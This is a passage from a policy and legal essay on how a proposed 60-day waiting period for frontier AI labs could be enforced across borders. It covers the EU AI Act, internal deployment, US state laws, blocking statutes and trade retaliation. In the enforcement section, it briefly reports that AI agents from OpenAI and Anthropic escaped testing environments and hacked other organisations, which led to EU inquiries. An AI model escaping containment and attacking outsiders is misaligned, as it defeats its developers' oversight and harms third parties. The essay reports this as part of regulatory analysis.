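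A fine of that size would not be enough to make the Toronto lab in the example observe a waiting period. Three per cent of its $40 billion turnover is $1.2 billion, while waiting 60 days costs it $2 billion. The lab would lose less by breaking the rule and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. Losing the market for a year would cost it $3 billion, so exclusion is the more serious threat.

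Two Italian cases show that the threat of exclusion from a market works well on a company that wants to stay but is weak against a developer that gives its models away. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, under the EU's privacy law. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, but it blocked Italian users itself and made enough changes to return about four weeks later. In January 2025, DeepSeek told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had already published its model weights, so Italians could still download and run the model.

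### How the forecasts have turned out

Before the AI Act took effect, researchers disagreed about how much influence it would have outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to follow some of its rules elsewhere and other countries to copy some of them. They thought this influence could extend to foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build other products on. The Brookings analysis predicted a strong effect on AI in manufactured products and international platforms, but a weak one on software that companies adapt to each place, because code is easier to vary than a production line. Almada and Radu also expected a limited effect, mainly on general-purpose models and on systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants.

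Nobody can yet test the predictions about high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed the duties that apply to them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The EU cited late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff about AI, but it strengthened the AI Office's powers and left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) had already reported that the Commission was considering a pause because of pressure from the US government and European companies.

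For general-purpose models, the best evidence that companies comply is that many signed the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had done so by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act, and the first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer. The signatures don't show that the EU changed how these companies work, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, and its safety chapter drew on similar practices.

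Companies have also delayed products in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months after bringing it to most of the world. OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived in February 2025, more than two months after its American launch, and Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months late. Meta went further in 2024 by withholding the licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from companies and individuals based in the EU. Most of these decisions had more to do with privacy or competition law than with the AI Act. These cases show that developers can easily hold a finished product back from Europe while releasing it elsewhere, and that the delays are usually short.

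Other countries have copied the Act only in part. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for high-impact systems and very large models, and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Vietnam has passed a law based on levels of risk, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in December 2024. But Canada's AI bill died in January 2025, Japan chose a law without penalties, and neither Britain nor the US federal government has adopted anything comparable. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought China more likely than the United States to copy the EU. California nevertheless requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as the EU's code does, though its lawmakers could also draw on the companies' own frameworks.

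The prediction of a limited effect has been the most accurate so far, but it has not been fully tested because the high-risk duties have been delayed. Crum's explanation is that governments facing such an uncertain technology borrow from one another's experiments, so no single law becomes the world standard.

Enforcement has barely begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents that summer in which their AI agents escaped from testing environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing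 formal investigations, which could open in December or January (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The Commission has not announced any fines under these powers.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers doubt that it does, because the Act exempts research and testing before release. If the Commission prevails, it will have used two American companies' desire to sell in Europe to supervise their work inside the laboratory. A waiting period that relied on market access would also have to supervise companies' laboratory work in this way.

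### Rules about how a developer made a model

A rule about a finished product is fairly easy to check. If the law says a chatbot must tell users that it is an AI, an inspector in Brussels can open the chatbot and see whether it does. The waiting period is harder to check this way because it concerns how a developer made the model. Two models could behave identically even if only one of their developers waited 60 days.

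Almada and Radu's main criticism of the AI Act is that the EU based it on product-safety law, which they think protects fundamental rights poorly because many harms to rights are hard to measure as product risks. Product-safety law is also an awkward basis for a waiting period, because the danger comes from research that may happen long before there is a product.

Governments sometimes ban the sale of goods because of how they were made elsewhere. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, even if the farm is in Iowa. The Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to the law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). If California had a waiting period and a lab moved to Texas to avoid it, California could try banning the sale within its borders of AI that the lab developed without waiting, though Congress could override the ban.

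Pork producers can supply California by keeping only some of their sows in larger pens, but a frontier lab can't divide its research as easily. To sell a compliant model in one market and a non-compliant one elsewhere, it would need two lines of development, and its researchers would have to avoid applying lessons from one to the other. A waiting period is therefore much harder to confine to one market than a rule about features. Bradford's theory suggests that if the market is large enough, a lab would observe the wait everywhere or withdraw from that market.

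A lab could also cheat by using its new model too early, which would be harder to detect than a breach of the EU's ban on cosmetics tested on animals. Since 2013 the EU has banned the sale of these cosmetics, even when the tests took place abroad. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban can apply when a company relies on such tests to show that its product is safe. Officials can find those tests in the safety file, because the company needs them there. A lab would have no such reason to disclose that it had used a model too early.

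### What the lab would have to prove

One big advantage of a sales ban over prosecution is that the government can put the burden of proof on the seller. Prosecutors pursuing the Toronto founders would need logs from Canadian computers to prove what happened. A market regulator could refuse to admit the successor until the lab showed that it had observed the wait.

The lab would have to show when it finished training the new model, what it used that model for over the next 60 days, and what went into the successor. Relevant evidence includes training logs, records of which employees and AI agents used each model, and the history of the successor's code. To make these records harder to falsify, the lab could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of them every day. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and changing the file afterwards would produce a different number.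 The regulator would not need to see any trade secrets until it opened an investigation.

Fingerprints show that nobody has altered the records, but not that the records are complete. The regulator would also have to compare the records with the lab's total computing power. If a lab had 100,000 chips and its records accounted for the use of 97% of them, the other 3,000 would still be enough for a lot of small experiments. The lab might also have rented chips in Norway without telling anyone.

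Regulators would therefore need to visit the laboratory and question its staff. American drug regulators already inspect factories in India and China that supply the United States. Under a 2012 law, they can treat a factory's drugs as unfit for sale if its owner refuses an inspection. A lab that wanted American customers would have a similar reason to let inspectors in, if the Canadian government allowed the visit. But while a drug inspector can sample a factory's output, an AI inspector would still have trouble telling safety testing from work on the successor. Employees are likely to be the best source on that. The AI Office launched a whistleblower tool along with its new powers, according to Mätzler, and the United States could offer engineers in Toronto a similar channel, with rewards.

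The penalty would have to allow for the chance that the lab escapes detection. In the invented example, skipping the 60-day wait saves the lab $2 billion, and the American market is worth $3 billion a year to it. If detection were certain, an exclusion of just over eight months would make cheating unprofitable. If the regulator caught only half of all violations, the exclusion would have to last more than 16 months, and if it caught a quarter, more than 32. The exclusion would also have to cover everything the lab sells. If it covered only the successor, the lab might not lose that much, because it could keep selling its older models and would soon have a newer one.

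## Models that are used for research and never sold

Market regulators usually start asking questions when a company wants to sell something, but a lab can break a waiting period without selling anything. The waiting period restricts a form of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of an unreleased model inside its own organisation, including for AI research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal deployment as upstream of public products, because the models a company uses in its laboratory affect what it can sell later and how soon. Internal deployment is also much harder to see, because regulators know only what the company tells them, whereas a model on sale produces user reports, press coverage and tests by competitors.

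### Three skipped waits before a sale

Suppose the Toronto company finishes a new, much stronger model every four months and starts using each one for research three days later. The dates below are invented.

| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | Finishes model A, and starts using it on 4 January to develop B |
| 1 May 2030 | Finishes B, and starts using it on 4 May to develop C |
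| 1 September 2030 | Finishes C, and starts using it on 4 September to develop D |
| 1 January 2031 | Finishes D and applies to sell it in the United States |

When the company applies to sell D, it has skipped three waits, the first almost a year earlier. If the regulator refused, the company would lose American sales, but it would still have D and could use it to develop E. If the regulator checked only the last step, the company could wait the full 60 days before using C, and D would pass even though the company skipped the waits for A and B.

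The gap between internal use and release has usually been shorter than a year. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in 2026, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. That is roughly the length of the proposed wait, so a regulator who first learns of a model when it goes on sale would learn of it at about the time the wait should be ending.

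The gap may grow if companies stop releasing their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many employees doubt that anyone can release the strongest models safely. Some see a solution in selling products for business, science and mathematics while keeping the strongest models internal. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company is also responsible for its own use of models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

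If the companies used their models only internally, a rule that depends on sales would not cover the models that matter most for a waiting period. IFP, an American think tank, adds that a widening gap between internal and public models could give a company great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion, though it calls these risks speculative.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

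The EU AI Act applies to AI models once a company places them on the EU market. It applies to AI systems, which combine a model with the software and tools that let it act, when a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Under *Article 3*, placing on the market can include supplying something for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". "Own use" seems to describe internal deployment, but that definition covers only systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to models.

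Article 2 also contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service.

On a narrow reading, these provisions do not cover internal models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a 2024 guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market, noting that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page also lists research before market release as exempt. A developer could then go through A, B and C without having any obligations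 to the EU for them.

Pistillo sets out a wider reading, which runs in four steps.

1. A lab that uses a model for research connects it to code, tools and computing power, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. When the lab gives its staff in the EU access to that system, it puts the system into service for its own use there.
3. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
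4. The duties for models therefore apply, unless one of the research exemptions does.

Pistillo thinks neither exemption would help much. Article 2(8) covers work on a model only until someone starts using the model for work. Article 2(6) covers only scientific research, which Recital 25 of the EU AI Act distinguishes from product-oriented research. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it would be exempt, while one that improves the training of the next commercial model would not. Pistillo concedes that scale is a doubtful test, since some scientific research, such as that at the Large Hadron Collider, is very large. Kwon and Casper agree that speeding up commercial model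 development shouldn't count as scientific research.

The third step is the weakest. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* goes on to exclude models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Its next sentence states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets this to mean that the exclusion does not apply to such models, which would include any frontier model. But a recital can only help interpret a law's articles, not override them, and Article 3 leaves research models out of the definition.

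The European Commission (2025) took a middle position in its guidelines on general-purpose models. They treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market when that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A lab would argue that designing a successor is not essential to the service it sells today, but the Commission could answer that a frontier lab without successors would soon have no service to sell. The guidelines aren't binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

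The wider reading is reasonable for a company whose researchers in Paris or Dublin use the internal model every day. It does little about the lab in Toronto, because each of Pistillo's routes requires a link to the EU, such as staff there or output used there. The lab could keep the model, its users and their results in Canada until the successor was ready. Even if a court then treated the successor as the internal system's output, only the duties for AI systems would apply. The heaviest of those duties apply to listed high-risk uses, which don't include AI research.

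### What the Code of Practice requires

The voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to providing the information a waiting period would need. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A company that signs must give the AI Office a report on each model. The report must cover how the company has used the model to develop other models and outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. Signatories may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by a standard they set themselves.

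Kwon and Casper point out that a company must file these detailed reports only when it places a model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework. In the Toronto example, the company would file its first report when it placed D on the market, and that report would describe how it had used D but not A, B or C.

The European Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life. This is sensible for a law meant to impose continuous duties. A waiting-period statute that copied the definition would have a large loophole, because a lab could keep training one model until it was far stronger and never have a "new" one. Such a statute would need to start another wait whenever a model's abilities rose by a set amount.

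### California and New York

Two American states have gone further than the EU by explicitly mentioning internal use. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws put their main duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table draws mostly on Kwon and Casper's comparison.

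| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Must cover catastrophic risk from internal use | Same |
| Reports to the state on internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
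| Whistleblower protection | For staff responsible for such incidents | None |
| Registration | None | Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, renewed every two years |
| Geographic limit | None stated | Models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state" |

Both laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The quarterly reports are summaries that the state cannot independently check, and they could arrive after a 60-day period had passed. Neither law limits what a developer may do with an internal model, so a lab could start using a new model to develop its successor on the third day and report this truthfully without breaking any rule.

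A lab that sells nothing has no revenue, so unless it belongs to a larger group, it doesn't meet the revenue test for a large developer and doesn't have to report on internal use.

Neither law depends on where a company has its headquarters. If the Toronto company had enough revenue and sold a model to New Yorkers, the RAISE Act would apply to that model. The act's geographic limit would exclude a model that the company trained and used only in Toronto. SB 53 has no such limit in its text, but California courts presume that state laws don't apply to conduct outside the state, as the state's supreme court did in 2011 in a case about Oracle's employees. California could argue that a developer selling to Californians must describe all the risks it runs, including those outside the state, but no court has ruled on this.

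The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, has a similar weakness. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a model without complying. But the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model that the developer kept in-house. Officials could still request that model's files if they knew it existed.

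### What the Constitution allows a state to do

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* gives states more freedom to pass laws that affect business in other states than many lawyers expected. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so California's rule on pens for sows mostly affected farms elsewhere. All nine justices rejected the producers' proposed rule that the Constitution nearly always forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control business outside the state. The earlier cases the producers relied on had mostly concerned laws that favoured a state's own businesses over those of other states.

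Four justices would have let the producers try to prove that the burden on interstate trade outweighed the benefit to California. A court with different members might give a lab that chance, and the lab would have a stronger case than the producers because it can't easily divide its research between markets. The Court also distinguished California's law from laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere by people with no connection to the state. Even if a Californian sales ban survived, the state could not order a Texas lab with no Californian customers or staff to wait, and if that lab never sold its models, California would have no sale to ban.

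The state would face another obstacle if the lab were foreign. To help Holocaust survivors with claims, California once required insurers doing business there to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because the law interfered with the president's diplomacy. A state law requiring records of a Canadian affiliate's research could fail for the same reason, especially if the president were negotiating with other countries about AI. Congress would not have this problem, so the fixes below assume a federal statute.

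### Checking a model's whole history

Congress could forbid the sale of any model unless the seller showed that every model used in making it had observed the wait. The Toronto company would then need records for A, B and C before it could sell D. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 applies a similar rule to goods. If any part of a product comes from the Chinese region of Xinjiang, American customs officials presume that forced labour was involved, even if the part has since passed through several factories. The importer can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence.

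A condition like this would affect a lab long before it sold anything, because a company that hoped to have American customers in 2031 would have to start keeping records and waiting in 2030.

A model's history is harder to trace than a solar panel's, though. Model A might have contributed only a data-filtering program or the idea for an experiment to D, and none of its weights. The statute would have to cover every model that did substantial work on the successor, including models from other companies. It would also need to let a lab that had broken the rule regain market access. If skipping one wait in 2030 permanently barred every later model, the lab would have no reason to start complying in 2031. Congress could restore access after the lab had opened its records and stopped work on successors for, say, twice the time it had gained.

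Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a more direct method, in which developers would need government approval before training a model as well as before releasing it. They compare this to drug approval, where the regulator is involved from an early stage, and to nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Approval before training would cover an American lab that never sold anything, but Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. The United States could enforce the requirement on a lab in Canada only by refusing to admit the finished product, so it would again need to check the product's history.

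### Conditions on the seller and its parent company

A ban could also depend on the seller's conduct instead of the product's history. Congress could exclude everything a developer sells from the American market if the developer uses any model in breach of the wait, including one it never means to release. In the earlier invented example, the Toronto lab made $3 billion a year from American customers. It would risk losing all of that on the third day of A's existence, even if it only used A internally. For labs that already have American customers, this would close most of the gap, provided that someone discovers the breach.

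The condition would have to cover the parent company and everything it controls. Otherwise the lab could put its research in one company and its sales in another. American banking law has had a similar rule since 1991, adopted after the collapse of the fraudulent bank BCCI. A foreign bank that wants an American branch generally has to show that its home authorities supervise the whole group.

A lab could still avoid a test based on ownership by licensing its models to an unrelated company. Congress would therefore also need the history condition, which applies to the model no matter who sells it. The European Commission's guidelines address a similar arrangement. They treat a company as the provider if it has a model built for it and sells that model under its own name.

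### Audits abroad and reports from cloud companies

A seller's promises mean little unless somebody can check them while the unreleased models are in use. Amodei wants companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The United States could make accepting such evaluators a condition of selling there. An evaluator working in Toronto under a contract with the company isn't exercising American government power on Canadian soil, so the rule in *Lotus* against acting inside another state is less of a problem.

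Governments that dislike foreign inspectors sometimes let them in. For more than a decade, China stopped American inspectors from examining the work of Chinese companies' auditors. In 2020 the US threatened by law to remove those companies from American stock exchanges, and Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022. The companies at risk were worth over a trillion dollars, so the threat was much larger than one against a single lab's sales. An AI evaluator would also have a harder job than the audit inspectors did, because hundreds of researchers, and perhaps thousands of AI agents, would be using the models, and the company could keep some of its work on computers that the evaluator didn't know about.

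Reports from cloud companies could help regulators find such computers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. A year later, before the department finished the rule, President Trump revoked the order requiring those reports. A similar rule could require cloud companies to report all the computing power a frontier developer rents, and the regulator could compare the total with the developer's own records. The rule would miss chips that the developer owns or rents from a Norwegian company.

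### Whether a lab has to sell in the end

Frontier research costs so much that today's leading companies must eventually sell their models, and then answer to the regulator. They spend tens of billions of dollars on computing, their investors expect revenue, and each loses customers if a rival's product is better. These pressures help explain why internal models have been only about two months ahead of public ones.

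A lab can earn money without selling its newest model. It can sell older models, or use the newest one to make other products, such as drug designs or software. A ban on selling the model would have to cover those products too, and it would be difficult to prove that a particular unreleased model had designed a drug. A lab could also earn money without any customers by using its model to trade on foreign stock markets.

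Investors will also fund research by a company that doesn't plan to sell ordinary products. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product, and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. That sum is small compared with what the leading labs spend.

The need for revenue also takes longer to constrain a lab than a 60-day rule does. A lab that had enough money for two years and finished a new model every four months would produce six models before it needed a customer. If AI speeds up research as much as supporters of a waiting period fear, the later models would come faster, and the lab might by then have one worth more to it than the American market.

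The reply fails completely for a government-funded lab. A state that wants frontier AI for its army or intelligence services doesn't need the lab to earn money, and it may prefer that nobody outside the country ever uses the model. The United States could still deny that lab chips, but it couldn't threaten to cut off sales the lab doesn't make.

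## How other states resist

In most of the examples so far, the Canadian government has merely declined to help. A government that wants to host the lab, or resents taking orders from Washington, can do much more. It can forbid people to obey the American rule, retaliate with a rule of its own, threaten the officials responsible, or refuse to collect the fines. Over time, it can also end its dependence on whatever the United States is withholding.

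### Forbidding people to comply

A blocking statute forbids people to comply with another state's extraterritorial rules. The EU adopted one in 1996 in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya that also restricted European companies, according to *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute*. The EU statute covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex. People and companies in the EU may not obey those laws, European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on them, and European traders harmed by the laws can sue for damages. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to obey a listed law if disobeying it would seriously damage the company's interests.

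In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and again threatened to penalize foreigners who dealt with certain Iranian companies. Eleven days after the sanctions returned, Telekom Deutschland cancelled all its contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Germany. The bank had always paid on time, and it needed its telephone and internet lines to do business in Germany. But Telekom belonged to a group that earned about half its turnover in the United States. When a Hamburg court ordered it to keep the lines open for the notice period, Telekom sent a second cancellation that gave no reasons.

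The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the EU's ruling in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021). The court held that a European company may not obey a listed American law even without an order from an American official, because the threat of punishment is enough to make such laws work. A company may still end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the sanctions, it has to prove that it wasn't. If it fails, a national court can cancel the termination, unless this would harm the company disproportionately.

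Telekom would have broken either German or US law, and the US penalty was far larger. The German fine for breaching the statute is at most €500,000, and In Principle's *US secondary sanctions* reports that only a few EU countries have introduced penalties. Telekom's parent company earned more than €35 billion in the United States in 2018. A company in that position has a strong incentive to comply with US law and not to disclose that it is doing so for that reason.

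The EU has also been slow to add laws to the annex. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, asked the Commission in May 2026 to use the statute to protect the International Criminal Court from US sanctions, according to Middle East Eye's *Spain's Sanchez asks EU to block US sanctions on ICC*. In August the United States sanctioned the court's president. In its press release *The US sanctions against ICC President and Senior Lawyer* (2026), the campaign group UEF was still asking the EU to act.

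A blocking statute would work poorly against the waiting period itself. The EU could add an American waiting period to the statute's annex, but it could hardly force a lab in Paris to use a new model for research on the third day, because the lab could say it was still testing the model. Nobody loses a service when a lab waits, so nobody would have the grounds to sue that Bank Melli had when it lost its phone lines. The EU would do much more damage by forbidding the lab to give its records to American officials, who need them to find out whether the lab waited.

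China has recently used its own laws in both ways. Its Commerce Ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021, and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed that June. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added Decree 834, on supply chains, and Decree 835, on foreign states' "improper" extraterritorial jurisdiction. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes the decrees as mostly organising and extending what already existed.

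Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes the first uses of China's 2021 rules and its newer Decree 835. On 2 May the Commerce Ministry used the 2021 rules to forbid everyone in China, including foreign companies' subsidiaries there, to comply with US sanctions on five refineries accused of trading with Iran. Companies can apply for an exemption, but those that comply with the sanctions without one risk being fined and being sued by the refineries. On 15 May the Justice Ministry used Decree 835 to forbid any person or organisation to assist an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. China took five years to issue an order under the 2021 rules but only about a month to use the new decree.

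In practice, China quietly encouraged some of the compliance that its refinery order publicly forbade. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) mentions reports that China's financial regulator advised banks to hold off on new loans to the same refineries, probably to protect the banks from American penalties.

The Nuctech order is the more relevant precedent for AI. If an American regulator asked a Chinese developer how it had used its unreleased models, the Chinese government could forbid the developer to answer. That would block an investigation, but it would not defeat a sales ban that requires the seller to prove it waited. The developer would lose the American market even if it had waited and wanted to say so.

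### Retaliating with the same kind of rule

At the end of September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they own at least half of. This Affiliates Rule was meant to stop companies such as Huawei from buying restricted American goods through subsidiaries, according to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*.

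On 9 October China announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. The controls covered goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. A $1,000 German motor could therefore need a Chinese licence if it contained $1 of Chinese rare earths. The usual threshold in the American de minimis rule is 25%. China also claimed control over foreign goods made with its rare-earth technology, much as the United States does with chips. Jones Day (2025) adds that the controls included a Chinese version of the Affiliates Rule.

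Three weeks later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. Kharon reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that this was in return for China suspending its rare-earth licensing. The United States also agreed to halve a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. China suspended the October controls and, separately, a near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

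China gave up less than this suggests. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), an unsigned brief, reports that exporters still need case-by-case licences for seven other rare earths, under controls China imposed in April 2025. China had already used those controls to win a concession. In July 2025 the United States lifted a six-week-old restriction on selling chip-design software to China, as part of a deal to resume rare-earth shipments.

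The United States kept its main controls on chips. American officials expected suspending the Affiliates Rule to spare companies only 245 licence applications, but a licence requirement also prevents sales for which companies never seek a licence. A blacklist that leaves out subsidiaries is easy to get round. A waiting period enforced through export controls would need a similar ownership rule, or a blacklisted lab could buy its chips through a new company.

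In November 2026 the United States and China extended their truce by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule suspended until 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives the same date for China's rare earth controls. A week later the United States issued its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The truce evidently did not stop the United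 States from adding controls, but China could now respond by reinstating its rare earth controls, a measure it has already tested.

Few other countries could do the same. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines and Taiwan has TSMC's factories, but both countries rely on the United States for their defence. Canada sells a lot of electricity to the United States. In March 2025 Ontario put a 25% surcharge on electricity sold to three American states, but suspended it a day later, after Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium.

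### Threatening the regulators

The United States resists other countries' extraterritorial rules too, especially European rules for American technology companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes or regulations. Canada had already cancelled its digital services tax in June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In December the American government suspended a technology agreement with Britain, partly over British digital rules, and named European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, that it might penalise in retaliation for EU regulation.

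The same month, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They included Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had accused OpenAI of blackmail in 2023. A visa ban does not directly harm the government whose officials it targets, but it gives future officials a personal reason to be cautious.

No AI duty has clearly changed because of this pressure. The best candidate is the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission proposed postponing in November 2025 while Washington was complaining about European regulation. But European companies, including ASML and Mistral, had already asked for a two-year pause that July, and the technical standards were late. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter more to American frontier labs, took effect on schedule.

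Pressure may have more effect on laws that governments have not yet passed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed an AI bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration. If that is right, a country considering its own waiting period might drop the idea before Washington made any threat, and nobody would attribute the decision to American pressure.

### Refusing to collect the fine

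Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to websites with British users, wherever the company is based. Ofcom, the regulator, has tried to enforce it against 4chan, an American forum. 4chan has no assets or operations in Britain, according to DIGIT.

Ofcom provisionally fined 4chan £20,000 in August 2025 for failing to answer requests for information under the UK's Online Safety Act. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington on 27 August. According to the law firm Katten, they argue, among other things, that the Act violates the First Amendment and that Ofcom sent its demands by email instead of through the legal assistance treaty between the UK and the US. Ofcom confirmed the fine in October, and in December it asked the American court to dismiss the case.

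In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000. City AM's *'Here's a picture of a hamster'* reports that £450,000 of this was for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography. 4chan responded with a cartoon of a giant hamster. It had not paid the earlier fines.

4chan's lawyers say American courts won't enforce foreign penal fines. Courts in most countries follow this long-standing principle. Britain also could not expect help from the American government, which was campaigning against the Online Safety Act. Ofcom therefore had almost no way to collect fines from 4chan, even though it had jurisdiction to regulate the site's service to British users.

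Ofcom can also ask a British court to order internet providers to block the site, or payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with it. These orders would protect most British users, which is all the Act requires. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that a platform need not restrict what people in other countries see.

If a Toronto lab ignored an American fine, the United States could block its products, but the research would continue in Canada and the waiting period would not achieve its purpose. The 4chan case also shows that a company with nothing in the regulating state may have little to fear. A frontier lab is more vulnerable than 4chan because it needs large amounts of money and a steady supply of chips, most of which are sold by American companies.

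### Doing without American technology

Countries can weaken American export controls by doing without American parts. European satellite makers tried this after the United States moved commercial satellites onto its list of military goods in 1999. The change effectively kept satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets, so the French company now called Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without any, and China launched several. The United States later found that an American supplier had sold controlled components that ended up in these satellites, and Thales Alenia dropped the product. By then, Congress had loosened the satellite rules, partly because American manufacturers were losing business.

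Removing American technology from advanced chips is much harder. China has spent heavily on it, but its chipmakers still produce far fewer AI chips than Nvidia sells. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine to rival ASML's. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first one.

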